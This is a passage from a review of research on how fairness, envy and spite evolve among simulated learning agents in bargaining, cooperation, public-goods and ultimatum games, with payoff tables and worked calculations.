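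A lifetime consists of 50 rounds with one randomly chosen partner. Players learn by fictitious play, which means that each one predicts its partner's next demand from the partner's past demands and makes the demand with the highest expected utility. In Torsell's version, a player starts with three random weights between 0 and 1, one for each demand its partner could make. The probability the player assigns to a demand is that demand's share of the total weight. Each time the partner makes a demand, that demand's weight grows by 0.02.

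Suppose a player starts with weights of 0.1 for a demand of 2.5, 0.3 for 5 and 0.6 for 7.5, so it believes there is a 60 per cent chance that its partner will demand 7.5. A selfish player demands 2.5, which it is sure to get, because demanding 5 would bring it only 2 on average. An inequity-averse player with the same beliefs demands 5, because its expected utility is about 1.94 from demanding 5 and about 1.56 from demanding 2.5.

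If both members of a pair start with these beliefs, their earnings depend on their preferences. Two selfish players each ask for 2.5 and leave half the units unclaimed for about ten rounds, until they have seen enough low demands to try 5. Each earns about 225 over its lifetime. Two inequity-averse players ask for 5 from the start and earn 250 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish player asks for 2.5 for about ten rounds while the other gets 5, so the selfish player earns about 225 and the other about 250.

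### Why the inequity-averse players win

Torsell simulated many such lifetimes with random starting beliefs. The table shows the average number of units that the player in each row earned over 50 rounds.

| Player | With a selfish partner | With an inequity-averse partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Inequity-averse | 236 | 234 |

The inequity-averse player earns more than the selfish player with either kind of partner, so it has the advantage in any mixture of the two types. It earns 8 units more when almost everyone is selfish and 11 more when almost everyone is inequity-averse. If types that earn more also grow faster, inequity aversion therefore takes over a very large population from any starting share above zero.

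In Torsell's game, each player updates its beliefs from its own partner's demands, so an inequity-averse player that keeps asking for 5 gradually teaches its partner to expect 5. Players don't need to know their partner's type or how common each type is. In Kim and Lee's bargaining game with hidden types, by contrast, the first player had to choose a bid to suit the average partner.

Inequity-averse players have an advantage partly because they reach agreement sooner. Once a pair settles on demands that add up to 10, its members earn 5 per round on average, however they split the units. Two players of the same type therefore lose units mainly in the rounds before they agree. Two selfish players took 6.1 rounds on average to agree, while two inequity-averse players took 2.8, which explains why the inequity-averse players earned 234 each and the selfish players 228.

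The other part comes from a reluctance to accept a small share. If a player expects its partner to ask for either 5 or 7.5, a selfish player asks for 2.5 once it thinks the higher demand is more than 50 per cent likely, while an inequity-averse player does so only above 71 per cent. Inequity aversion has less effect on how readily a player asks for 7.5. If the partner might ask for 2.5 or 5, a selfish player asks for 7.5 once it thinks the lower demand is more than 67 per cent likely, and an inequity-averse player does so above 73 per cent.

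About 90 per cent of mixed pairs ended up splitting the units equally. The inequity-averse player got the larger share in another 7.2 per cent, and the selfish player in 2.1 per cent. Over the 45 or so rounds left after a typical pair agrees, that difference adds up to 11 or 12 units on average, which is most of the gap between 236 and 223.

Learning affects selection because it determines how soon a pair reaches an equilibrium and which one. An analysis of equilibria alone would miss both effects. With α and β at 0.25, every kind of pair has the same three equilibria: the equal split and the two unequal ones. If all pairs played the equal split, both types would earn 250 and selection would favour neither.

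The reluctance to accept a small share comes from envy. Because Torsell always gave envy and guilt the same strength, the simulations do not show how well either would do alone.

### How far the bargaining result holds

Torsell also tried guilt strengths of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With every type of partner, a player's own earnings rose or stayed the same with each increase, so a strength of 1 would do best of the values tried. Two players with that strength always ask for 5 and earn the full 250. Selection in this game alone could therefore raise guilt to a level that Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible in people.

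Changing the high and low demands gave the following averages, again with α and β at 0.25.

| Possible demands | Selfish, with selfish | Inequity-averse, with selfish | Selfish, with inequity-averse | Inequity-averse, with inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | 179 | 194 | 192 | 205 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 212 | 222 | 212 | 224 |
| 3, 5, 7 | 234 | 243 | 230 | 240 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 222 | 222 | 222 | 223 |

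Inequity aversion has a clear advantage in the first three games but almost none in the last. There it is only weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse but does better only with an inequity-averse partner. This is probably because 4 and 6 are so close that the penalty for an unequal split is only 0.5, too little to change many choices. A few inequity-averse players in a selfish population would earn the same as everyone else, to the nearest unit, so at first they would spread mostly by chance.

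The main result also held when each extra unit was worth less to players who already had more. Inequity aversion took over in 990 of 1,000 simulated populations of 200 players. The ten exceptions were among the 87 populations that started with 20 or fewer inequity-averse players, and inequity aversion took over in the other 77.

Inequity aversion may help partly because it makes up for poor starting beliefs, which are random in this model. In the earlier example, the selfish player settled for 2.5 because it wrongly expected a greedy partner, and inequity aversion protected the other player from the same mistake. If players were born expecting a demand of 5, both types would ask for 5 immediately and earn the same. The evolved rewards in Singh and colleagues' experiments similarly made up for the limits of a learner.

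### A rule that pursues both efficiency and equality

McAvoy and colleagues studied cooperation instead of bargaining. Their main example is the donation game, which is the same as the earlier prisoner's dilemma except that cooperating raises the partner's payoff by 2 instead of 3. Cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by 1, so mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round. Pairs play for many rounds. A player's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

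Players learn between these long games. At each step, a player considers a slightly different strategy, with each probability changed by at most 0.1. A selfish learner adopts the new strategy if doing so would earn it more against its partner's current strategy.

The competing rule, fairness-mediated team learning, sometimes adopts a change that raises the pair's joint payoff and sometimes one that narrows the gap between the two payoffs. It uses the joint payoff as its test with probability

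ω = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

and the gap otherwise. Here d is the current gap, and σ, which sets how much inequality the learner tolerates, is 0.1 in the donation game. When payoffs are equal, the learner considers only the joint payoff. With a gap of 0.1 it does so 61 per cent of the time, and with a gap of 0.3 only about 1 per cent of the time.

Only about 6 per cent of selfish pairs ended up cooperating with each other, and nearly all the rest defected. When one member of the pair used the team rule, more than 99 per cent of pairs ended up cooperating.

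### How one learner leads a selfish partner to cooperate

Suppose both players always defect. Their payoffs are equal, so the team learner looks only for changes that raise the joint payoff. Each time it cooperates, it loses 1 but its partner gains 2, so it accepts a change to occasional cooperation. This opens a gap between their payoffs, and the learner then looks for changes that narrow the gap, such as cooperating less often after its partner has defected.

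These changes can gradually make the team learner's cooperation depend on what its partner does. While the partner always defects, the team learner's response to cooperation affects neither player's payoff, so its probabilities of cooperating after the partner cooperates can drift up from zero as part of changes it accepts for other reasons. Suppose it now cooperates with probability 0.7 after its partner cooperates and 0.1 after its partner defects. The partner then loses 1 by cooperating once, but gains an expected 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 in the next round. Even a selfish partner therefore does better by cooperating more, and both players end up earning more than they did at the start.

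A selfish learner in the same position would reject the first step, since it would lose 1 and gain nothing immediately. It judges each change by what its partner does now, without considering what its partner might learn to do later. *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* identifies the same limit in reinforcement learners who invest in a joint project. Their partners respond to changes in investment too slowly for trial-and-error learning to take the response into account. An inherited preference can still favour the first step.

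In the donation game, however, inequity aversion would not be enough to move learners from mutual defection to cooperation. A player who cooperates for one round while its partner defects loses 1 and falls 3 behind, so its Fehr-Schmidt utility for that round is −1 − 3α. However weak its envy is, it does better by defecting, and guilt has no effect because the player is behind. Simulations by McAvoy and colleagues support this. A learner that combined its own payoff with equality produced results similar to those of two selfish learners.

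The other simplified rules also failed. Learners that pursued only equality often reached equal but low payoffs, while most that pursued only the joint payoff cooperated unconditionally and let selfish partners exploit them. Concern for the joint payoff leads learners to start cooperating, and concern for equality limits how much a defector can gain from their cooperation.

### Where the rule falls short

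The rule's success depends on whether one player can improve the joint payoff without the other's help. The table covers the donation game and seven others. It lists a player's payoffs in this order: both cooperate, cooperate alone, defect alone, both defect. The two percentage columns show how often pairs came close to the highest possible joint payoff.

| Game | Payoffs | Two selfish learners | Team learner and selfish learner |
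|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 6% | Over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is best | 3, −1, 9, 0 | 5% | Over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma where cooperating alone lowers the total | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 3% | 20% |
| Stag hunt where cooperating alone raises the total | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 63% | 90% |
| Stag hunt where cooperating alone lowers the total | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 38% | 60% |
| Snowdrift game where mutual cooperation is best | 3, 0, 4, −1 | 25% | 98% |
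| Snowdrift game where taking turns is best | 3, 0, 9, −1 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Hero game | 1, 3, 2, 0 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the partner cooperates, and defecting is best if the partner defects. In the second stag hunt, mutual defection gives the pair a total of 4. If one player switches to cooperating alone, the total falls to 3 and the payoffs become unequal, and the team learner rejects the change for both reasons. Two team learners can therefore get stuck in mutual defection, because each revises its strategy separately. The team learner's rule still helps because pairs that start with random strategies are less likely to end up defecting. Team learners can also get stuck in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma in the third row.

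Equality can also be the wrong goal when players differ. McAvoy and colleagues tested a donation game in which one player's cooperation was worth 2 to its partner and the other's was worth 5. The original rule did better than selfish learning, but aiming for equal payoffs limited how well it did. A revised rule measured fairness by how much the payoffs would change if the players swapped strategies, so two players who always cooperated counted as treating each other fairly. With a selfish partner, a learner using this rule reached the fair and most productive outcome in more than 99 per cent of runs.

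### When selection acts before learning has finished

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules compete. Players met random partners and revised their strategies a set number of times, after which selection favoured the rule with the higher average payoff. In the donation game, selfish learning won when players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise. With somewhat more, the winner was whichever rule was common enough at the start. After about 60 chances, the team rule could take over even if only one player in a thousand used it at first.

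The outcome changes because the team learner loses payoff before it gains any. After a few revisions, it has started to cooperate but its selfish partner has not yet responded. Given enough time, the partner learns to cooperate too. According to McAvoy and colleagues, selection favours selfish learning when learning rules change about as fast as strategies, but not when the rules change much more slowly.

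The team rule spreads even though, in every game studied, the selfish member of a mixed pair earned at least as much as the team learner. Selection depends on average payoffs over all partners. In the long run, a rare team learner in a selfish population earns about 1 per round, while selfish learners earn less than 0.1 with one another. The advantage shrinks as the rule spreads, because a selfish learner whose partners all use the team rule also earns about 1. Selection therefore does little to remove the last selfish learners.

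These results count only the payoff after the final revision, not what a player lost earlier. If fitness were the total earned over a lifetime, as in Torsell's model, the team rule would probably need more than 60 revisions to win. Torsell's inequity-averse players don't need to wait long, because asking for half can benefit them from the first round. By contrast, players who cooperate in the donation game or clean in Cleanup must first give something up for others.

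This gives another reason for the 4-million-step wait in the experiment by Wang, Hughes and colleagues. If selection copied reward functions before co-players had adapted, it would mostly reflect the reward an agent immediately gives up by cleaning or holding back. The thresholds of 20 and 60 can't be converted into training steps, because each revision in McAvoy and colleagues' model compares two strategies exactly over a long game. A neural network makes many small, noisy updates, so experimenters would have to measure how long co-players take to respond.

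The team rule won in the long run in every prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt in the table, and in the first snowdrift game. In the last two games, neither rule had much of an advantage, because selfish pairs already reached the highest joint payoff. They usually divided it unequally, with equal outcomes in only 22 per cent of runs in the snowdrift game and 32 per cent in the hero game. The team rule made equal payoffs almost certain, but selection depended only on the average payoff, so concern for equality spread in these simulations only when it raised players' payoffs.

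For the same reason, anything that makes selfish learners more successful could weaken selection for a social preference. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found that selfish learners always ended up defecting when they all learned at the same speed. When their speeds varied, they came close to the highest collective payoff, because slow learners kept rewarding cooperation until the rest of the population caught up. Wang, Hughes and colleagues let learning rates mutate, so their agents may also have differed in learning speed.

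Evolution can also change how closely learners follow payoffs. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) lets this sensitivity evolve and notes that erratic learners sometimes act against their immediate interests. An experiment that lets both rewards and learning settings evolve would therefore need to test which of them caused any cooperation that emerged.

### What the two models leave out

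In both models, the researchers designed the fair type, and selection only changed how common it was. McAvoy and colleagues chose σ for most games by testing which value earned the team learner the most against a selfish partner, although they report similar results with a single value for all their main examples. Neither model shows that mutation would produce a concern for fairness in a population that had none.

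Which learners selection favours also depends on which rivals they face. McAvoy and colleagues also describe a coercive learner that tries to earn twice as much as its partner and raises the joint payoff only once it does. Against selfish learners in the donation game, it earned 1.18 on average, while they earned 0.59. A team learner earns about 1 against the same partners, so a coercive newcomer to a selfish population would at first do better than a team learner. The researchers did not include the coercive learner in their evolutionary comparison, and its long-term success would depend on how it fared against other coercive learners.

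There is some evidence that people learn in a way that resembles the team rule. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer without knowing what their opponent was. Against a strongly generous program, cooperation rose from 31 to 85 per cent. Against a program that took most of the gains for itself, cooperation stayed at about a third, although cooperating paid participants equally well in both cases. This is evidence against purely selfish learning, but people may also have been retaliating against a greedy opponent.

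Both models also keep the same two players together while they learn. An inequity-averse bargainer affects everything its partner sees, and a team learner can reward one particular player or withhold cooperation from it. In the Cleanup and Harvest experiment, co-players change every episode and learn from many other agents, so one agent with an unusual reward function has much less influence on what the others learn. McAvoy and colleagues expect learning rules to matter most in pairs, because withholding cooperation in a larger group punishes everyone in it.

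Finally, neither kind of learner is a deep reinforcement learning agent. Torsell's players know the payoff of every combination of demands and only have to estimate what their partner will do. McAvoy and colleagues' players adjust five probabilities and can reliably tell whether a change would help. An agent in Cleanup has to discover from pixels that cleaning makes apples grow, and its co-players have to learn from noisy rewards that its cleaning depends on what they do. The co-players may never learn this, in which case the agent would collect fewer apples because of its preference, and they would treat it no differently.

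## How aversion to being behind can evolve

Selection acts differently on envy and guilt. Guilt makes an agent give something up while it is ahead, whereas envy can benefit the agent more directly, as in Torsell's bargaining game and the policing of greedy neighbours in Harvest. If selection compares agents with one another, envy can also spread for a reason unrelated to fairness, because an agent can improve its chances of being selected by making a rival poorer.

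*The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013) is the most direct attempt to evolve an aversion to being behind. In its simulated public goods game, a dislike of being treated worse than others took over every population tested, and punishment of free-riders evolved along with it. But the preference that evolved was not quite envy, and the selection scheme put punishers at an unusually small disadvantage.

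### A public goods game with evolving punishment

The agents live in groups of four. In each period they contribute to a common project, which returns 1.6 units for every unit contributed, and they share the return equally. A contributor therefore gets back only 0.4 of each unit it puts in. The agents then see what everyone contributed and can punish those who gave less than they did. An agent whose propensity to punish is k spends k units for each unit of difference between their contributions, and its target loses three times what the agent spends. With k = 0.25, an agent that contributes 16 units spends 2 to punish one that contributes 8, and the target loses 6.

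Each agent has three traits: its contribution, its k, and a rule that determines when it is dissatisfied. A dissatisfied agent changes its contribution and its k by small random amounts, up or down. It doesn't check whether the change helped, and it has no utility function to maximise. Its preference only determines whether it keeps searching.

In each period, an agent also pays living costs equal to the group's average earnings, so it gains wealth only when it earns more than that average. An agent whose wealth falls below zero dies. Its replacement inherits traits from the survivors, weighted toward the wealthier ones, with small mutations.

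Hetzer and Sornette tried seven rules. In the first simulations, all agents in a population followed the same rule and started out contributing nothing and punishing nobody. The table compares an agent with the average of the rest of its group, except in the last row.

| An agent changes its behaviour when it has | Punishment that evolved |
|---|---|
| contributed at least as much but earned no more | Settled at k of about 0.25 |
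| contributed no more but earned at least as much | Much stronger, never settled |
| either of these mismatches | Much stronger, never settled |
| earned less | Much stronger, never settled |
| earned more | Much stronger, never settled |
| earned less or more, beyond a set tolerance | Weak with a wide tolerance, ever stronger with a narrow one |
| earned less than in its own previous period (selfish) | Weak |

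Envy in the Fehr-Schmidt sense corresponds to changing whenever one has earned less. The rule that evolved also takes contributions into account, so it is better described as a dislike of being underpaid. Suppose one agent does 70 per cent of the work and another 30 per cent, and each receives half the proceeds. The penalty in the Fehr-Schmidt formula is zero because their earnings are equal, but the agent that did more work is underpaid. Hetzer and Sornette use "inequity aversion" only for a dislike based on comparing earnings with effort, and "inequality aversion" for a dislike of unequal earnings.

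### Why the dislike of being underpaid won

In a second set of simulations, the dislike of being underpaid competed with each of the other rules in turn. Every population started without it, so it first appeared through mutation. It took over in all six pairings, including the one against envy. Agents with this rule were richer on average, lived longer and changed their behaviour less often.

Part of the explanation is what a low contributor gains. Suppose some group members contribute one unit less than the rest, and everyone has the same k. The next table, calculated from the model's equations, shows how much more a low contributor earns than a high one.

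| Low contributors in the group of four | Low contributor's lead | Lead disappears at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 8k | k = 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 − 4k | k = 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | No value of k |

A single low contributor saves one unit, but three punishers each spend k to reduce its payoff by 3k, for a total loss of 9k. When there are two low contributors, each faces only two punishers, so punishment has to be stronger to remove their advantage.

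These thresholds match the simulations. When Hetzer and Sornette fixed k at different values, cooperation appeared at about 0.125 and levelled off at about 0.25. Below 0.125, agents that contributed more than the others were underpaid, so they kept changing at random. Because k could not fall below zero, these changes eventually pushed it past 0.125 in some groups. Groups with k between 0.125 and 0.2 were unstable and lost more members, but near 0.25 contributors were no longer underpaid and stopped changing. A k near 0.25 also sustained full cooperation at the lowest total cost of punishment.

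In a group of envious agents, at least one keeps changing as long as earnings differ, because somebody earns less than the rest of the group.

The selfish agents were weak opponents. They changed their behaviour after any drop in earnings, even if another agent had caused it, and Hetzer and Sornette attribute much of the agents' poor performance to these fluctuations. The selfish learners that McAvoy and colleagues studied adopted only changes that raised their own payoff. So it is unclear whether agents averse to being behind would also defeat selfish agents that learn well.

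### How well the model matches people

The evolved punishment closely matches what people do in the laboratory. Hetzer and Sornette used data from three public goods experiments with students in Zurich and Boston, who also played in groups of four and could take away about 3 units for each unit they spent. The participants' median k was also about 0.25. It did not differ significantly from the median of the simulated agents that disliked being underpaid (p = 0.943), but it did differ significantly from the medians under all the other rules. The researchers did not adjust any parameter to obtain the match.

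Still, the model matches the experiments on a single number, and judging by the thresholds above, that number seems to depend on the group size and the threefold loss. Both values were taken from the experiments, so experiments with other values would be a harder test. If each unit spent on punishment took 2 units from the target instead of 3, the threshold for two low contributors would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, so the model would probably predict much stronger punishment.

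In a companion paper, *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* (2013), Hetzer and Sornette combined the evolutionary approach with an expected utility model. They again attributed punishment in the laboratory to aversion to disadvantageous inequity.

Animal research also suggests that a dislike of getting less is the more common form of inequity aversion. Hetzer and Sornette cite reports of monkeys rejecting unequal rewards and of dogs reacting when they go unrewarded, although another study casts doubt on whether apes dislike inequity at all.

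### When harming a rival pays

Hetzer and Sornette's selection scheme removes most of the cost of punishing, although they write that nothing built into their evolutionary environment favours costly punishment in advance. An agent that spends 1 unit on punishment loses 1 and its target loses 3, so the average of the four agents falls by 1. Living costs equal that average, so they also fall by 1. The punisher therefore ends up with the same wealth as if it had not punished, and is no closer to death, unless average earnings are so low that a fixed minimum cost takes over. Each of the two bystanders gains 1, so it is still better to let somebody else punish.

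In general, if an agent pays c to take h from one of the others, its standing against their average changes by

h/(n − 1) − c

where n is the number of agents that selection compares. With c = 1, h = 3 and n = 4, this is exactly zero. With a smaller group or a more damaging punishment, an agent would gain from harming others, whether or not they had done anything unfair.

Many evolutionary models assume a population so large that the first term disappears. One example is the standard replicator equation, in which a type's share of the population grows when that type earns more than average. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) points out that this equation rules out spite, which it defines as harming oneself to harm another more. The paper proposes a version in which selection depends on local outcomes instead of the state of the whole population.

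*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended to finite populations the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare alternatives cannot invade. An agent in a finite population competes only against the others, so lowering the others' average payoff can help it as much as raising its own.

Biologists reach the same condition through Hamilton's rule. When relatedness is measured against the average of a population of N that includes the agent, every other member has a slightly negative relatedness to it, −1/(N − 1). Multiplying this by a negative effect gives a positive number, so harming others can satisfy the rule. *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* (1979) applied this kind of reasoning to animals that keep others away from resources by holding larger territories than they need.

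Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that such behaviour is actually selfish. Harming others at random reduces the competition that an agent or its offspring faces, and the agent gains more from this than it loses by doing the harm. Harm is spiteful in Hamilton's sense only if it lowers the agent's own lifetime fitness. Such harm can evolve only if the agent directs it at less-related individuals, to the benefit of more-related ones. Patel and colleagues reanalysed the territory model and found a stable territory size of 1/(aN), where a is the cost per unit of territory and N is the population size. With a cost of 0.05, the stable size is 2 units in a population of 10 and 0.4 in a population of 50.

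Biologists classify behaviour by its effect on fitness, whereas the earlier comparison of social preferences classified agents by what raises or lowers their utility. An agent can therefore have a spiteful preference and still behave selfishly in the biological sense, and selection for relative payoff favours this combination.

### What a fine is worth in Cleanup and Harvest

In Cleanup and Harvest, a fine reduces its user's reward by 1 and its target's by 50, so the formula gives a change of 50/(n − 1) − 1 in the user's standing. This calculation ignores retaliation and anything the target learns from the fine.

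| Agents that selection compares | Change in the user's standing per fine |
|---|---|
| 5 | +11.5 |
| 10 | +4.6 |
| 50 | +0.02 |
| 51 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | −0.95 |

How much imposing a fine changes an agent's standing against the average depends on the size of the population in which agents compete to be copied, not on the number of players in an episode. In the population of 50 that Wang, Hughes and colleagues used, imposing a fine had almost no effect on that standing. Selection against fining may therefore have been much weaker than the agent's direct loss of 1 suggests.

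The effect also depends on how selection compares agents. In a population of 50, the user gains 49 relative to the agent it fined and loses 1 relative to each of the other 48, for an average gain of 0.02. If selection depended only on rank, a fine would help only if it moved the user past its target, and the user could drop a place if another agent was less than 1 unit behind.

Even infrequent retaliation can cancel the benefit of fining. In a population of 10, being fined in return lowers an agent's standing by about 49.9, so fining no longer improves its standing on average once more than about one fine in eleven provokes another. With five agents, the limit is a little under one in four. Envy in other agents could limit spite, because a target that has just lost 50 is more likely to be behind and to retaliate.

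### Telling envy from spite

Fining a co-player raises an agent's standing by the same amount whether the agent is behind or ahead. An envious agent stops fining a co-player once it is ahead, but a spiteful agent continues and gains more standing. If higher standing were the only advantage of fining, and co-players did not retaliate, selection in a small population should therefore favour spite over envy. A preference that applies only when an agent is behind needs some other advantage, such as holding out for a better share or deterring those who take too much.

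An envious agent differs from a spiteful one in whether it still harms others when it is ahead of them. In the formula that Hughes and colleagues adopted, the envy term is zero when the agent is ahead, so an envious agent gains nothing by making a poorer co-player even poorer. The table shows how one fine changes a player's utility in a two-player game. The spiteful player's utility is its own payoff minus half of the other player's.

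| Preference | 60 units behind the target | 60 units ahead of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Envy, α = 0.5 | +23.5 | −1 |
| Envy and guilt, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3 | +23.5 | −15.7 |
| Spite | +24 | +24 |

An experimenter who saw these players only when they were behind could hardly tell them apart. The total number of fines, which Wang, Hughes and colleagues reported, doesn't distinguish them either. Hetzer and Sornette's model can't distinguish them because its agents can punish only those who contributed less. Hetzer and Sornette excluded spite deliberately, and they note that people in some cultures also punish those who contribute more.

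In a group of five, an agent may be ahead of one co-player and behind another, so experimenters should check whether it is ahead of the one it fines. They should compare the same quantity that the agent's reward function compares. If that quantity is a recent running total, an agent that leads over the whole episode may still be behind according to its reward function.

In Harvest, an agent that is ahead might fine a poorer neighbour out of selfishness rather than spite, to keep it away from a patch of apples. The clearest evidence of spite would therefore come from fines near the end of an episode, when few apples are left to gain. The extra-apple test suggested earlier for evolved reward networks avoids this problem. When a co-player that is already behind the agent gets the apple, the agent's intrinsic reward should fall if the agent is spiteful and stay the same if it is only envious.

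## Telling a fair preference from fair behaviour

An agent can behave fairly without having any preference about what others receive. Two selfish learners may divide a sum equally because each has learned that this brings it the most reward in the long run. So if agents in an evolving population start to share, they haven't necessarily become averse to inequity. To find out, experimenters have to examine the reward function or put the agents in situations where a selfish agent would stop sharing.

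### Selfish learners that split evenly

The clearest example comes from the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. In a single round, a selfish responder should accept anything above zero, so a selfish proposer should offer very little. Yet most people offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders often reject offers below 20 per cent.

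Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, tested whether selfish learning could produce this pattern. Their agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Two agents repeatedly divided a sum of 1, taking turns as proposer. The proposer offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chose one of the same values as its minimum acceptable offer. Each agent saw both choices from the previous round and learned only from its own payoff.

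The outcome depended on the learning rate and the discount factor. Agents with a low learning rate retain more of their past experience, because each new result changes their estimates less. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, most pairs settled on equal splits. When the discount factor was only 0.1, they settled on offers of 0.3. With both settings at 0.9, equal splits appeared but were unstable.

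A high discount factor matters because refusing a low offer gives up reward now for the chance of better offers later. Suppose the roles are fixed, as in a variant that gave similar results. With a discount factor of 0.9, a responder that accepts 0.3 in every round gets a discounted total of 3. If it refuses k times and then receives 0.5 in every round, it gets 5 × 0.9ᵏ, which exceeds 3 if k is at most 4. With a discount factor of 0.1, the responder loses more from even one refusal than it can gain later.

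The simulated agents settled on their splits by trial and error. During roughly the first 60,000 rounds, they dropped the choices that led to failed deals or gave too much away. Responders that received 0.3 then sometimes tried demanding 0.5. If the proposer raised its offer, both agents kept getting paid and stuck with the equal split. If the responder gave in first, the pair stuck with 0.3. Once a pair had settled, an occasional refusal hardly ever changed its behaviour. By Zheng and colleagues' equations, one refusal is enough to make a settled proposer raise its offer only if the proposer's learning rate is above 0.8, given a discount factor of 0.9.

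Fair splits also became less common as the low offer rose, from nearly all choices at 0.1 to about half at 0.45. An envious responder would also refuse 0.1 more readily than 0.45, so this pattern cannot show whether a responder is envious or just holding out for more.

The researchers measured behaviour after 100 million rounds, so these agents had a long time to influence one another. In a larger simulation, 50 agents on a ring chose the fair option more than 80 per cent of the time, but each played only with its two neighbours and kept separate tables for each. In Cleanup and Harvest, co-players change, so an agent that taught a greedy partner to share would rarely benefit.

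The result also depends on what the agents can observe. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), purely selfish agents always ended up with the low offer when the proposer could see only its own last offer and not the responder's demand. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dependence on information in the prisoner's dilemma. Selfish Q-learners can learn to cooperate in that game too, and the two players earn nearly equal rewards under most learning settings.

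### When fairness is part of the reward

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a fairness objective to the same game. Both agents received an extra reward whenever their payoffs were equal, and a weight between 0 and 1 determined how much that reward counted relative to their own payoffs. The researchers set the weight themselves, so the "evolution" in the title refers to how behaviour changed during learning, not to selection among preferences.

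With a weight of zero, proposers offered half about 85 per cent of the time. This rose to almost 100 per cent as the weight increased, but responders' demands did not shift steadily. With an extra reward of 0.2 and a weight of 0.2, they mostly demanded half. At a weight of 0.5, most would accept 0.3, although proposers now always aimed to offer half. At 0.8, most demanded half again. When only fairness counted, they chose all three demands about equally often, including 0.8, because a failed deal leaves both players with nothing and so counts as equal.

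A responder that demands half may therefore care less about fairness than one that would accept a share of 0.3. The game also doesn't show whether an agent dislikes being ahead, being behind or both, because the extra reward depends only on whether payoffs are equal.

### Reputation and other selfish reasons to cooperate

Selfish agents may also behave well towards strangers if others learn of their choices. In the ultimatum game, proposers have no reason to offer more than 0.3 to a responder known to accept it, so a selfish responder might refuse 0.3 now to get better offers from other proposers later.

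In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) studied reputation among 500 Q-learners that played the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Each agent saw whether its own reputation and its partner's were good or bad, and a central rule updated both reputations after each game. Under a rule called Stern Judging, an agent gets a good reputation by cooperating with a good partner or defecting against a bad one, and a bad reputation otherwise. Under Simple Standing, only defecting against a good partner earns a bad reputation. Both rules led to cooperation once enough agents started to treat good and bad partners differently.

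The population collapsed into defection under three other rules, including image scoring. Image scoring gives every cooperator a good reputation and every defector a bad one, so an agent that refuses to help a known defector damages its own reputation. These results are preliminary, and the agents chose only whether to cooperate, not how to divide a sum.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when a good reputation is worth its cost. If cooperation costs c and gives the partner b, selfish learners can keep cooperating with partners in good standing when

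γq > c/b

where γ is the discount factor and q is the probability that an agent sees its partner's reputation. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, a discount factor of 0.9 requires q to be above about 0.37. This result is for image scoring, which failed in Chiva Gil's simulations. But Geng and colleagues' agents always defected against partners with a bad reputation and only had to learn how to treat the others.

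Sometimes the environment itself makes cooperation pay. Geng and colleagues also studied groups that share a resource with a good state and a degraded one. Each defector makes degradation more likely, and the resource recovers only if everyone contributes. Selfish learners keep contributing in both states if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

where k is the group size, and r_A and r_B are the factors that multiply contributions in the good and degraded states. For a group of five with factors of 3.5 and 1.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is 5.3, so cooperation is stable. Restraint in Harvest could have a similar selfish explanation if agents can learn how soon overharvesting will hurt them.

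Agents may cooperate because they haven't learned enough. Geng and colleagues found that selfish learners in a one-shot game can keep cooperating if they start with optimistic estimates and explore too little, although defecting would earn them more. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, this can happen when agents choose at random less than about 42 per cent of the time. Repeating an experiment with more exploration would help reveal such cases.

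### What each preference predicts

A test of preferences should remove any later reward for behaving well and create unequal payoffs. When everyone earns the same, neither guilt nor envy lowers anyone's reward, so we learn little about the preferences of a population that always shares equally.

The table shows what four types of agent would do in two-player tests. The altruistic agent adds half of its partner's payoff to its own, and the spiteful agent subtracts half. The inequity-averse agent has α = 1 and β = 0.8. An agent is "ahead" or "behind" when the gap between the two payoffs is too large for its choice to reverse.

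| Test | Selfish | Altruistic | Spiteful | Inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the partner's payoff in the reward function | Reward stays the same | Reward rises | Reward falls | Reward rises when ahead, falls when behind |
| Train new agents in the prisoner's dilemma | Always defect | Always cooperate | Always defect | Do what the partner does |
| Train new agents in the cleaning game | Do the opposite of the partner | Do the opposite of the partner | Always eat | Do what the partner does |
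| Offer a choice to pay 1 so that the partner gains 3 | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Pays only when ahead |
| Offer a choice to pay 1 so that the partner loses 3 | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays only when behind |
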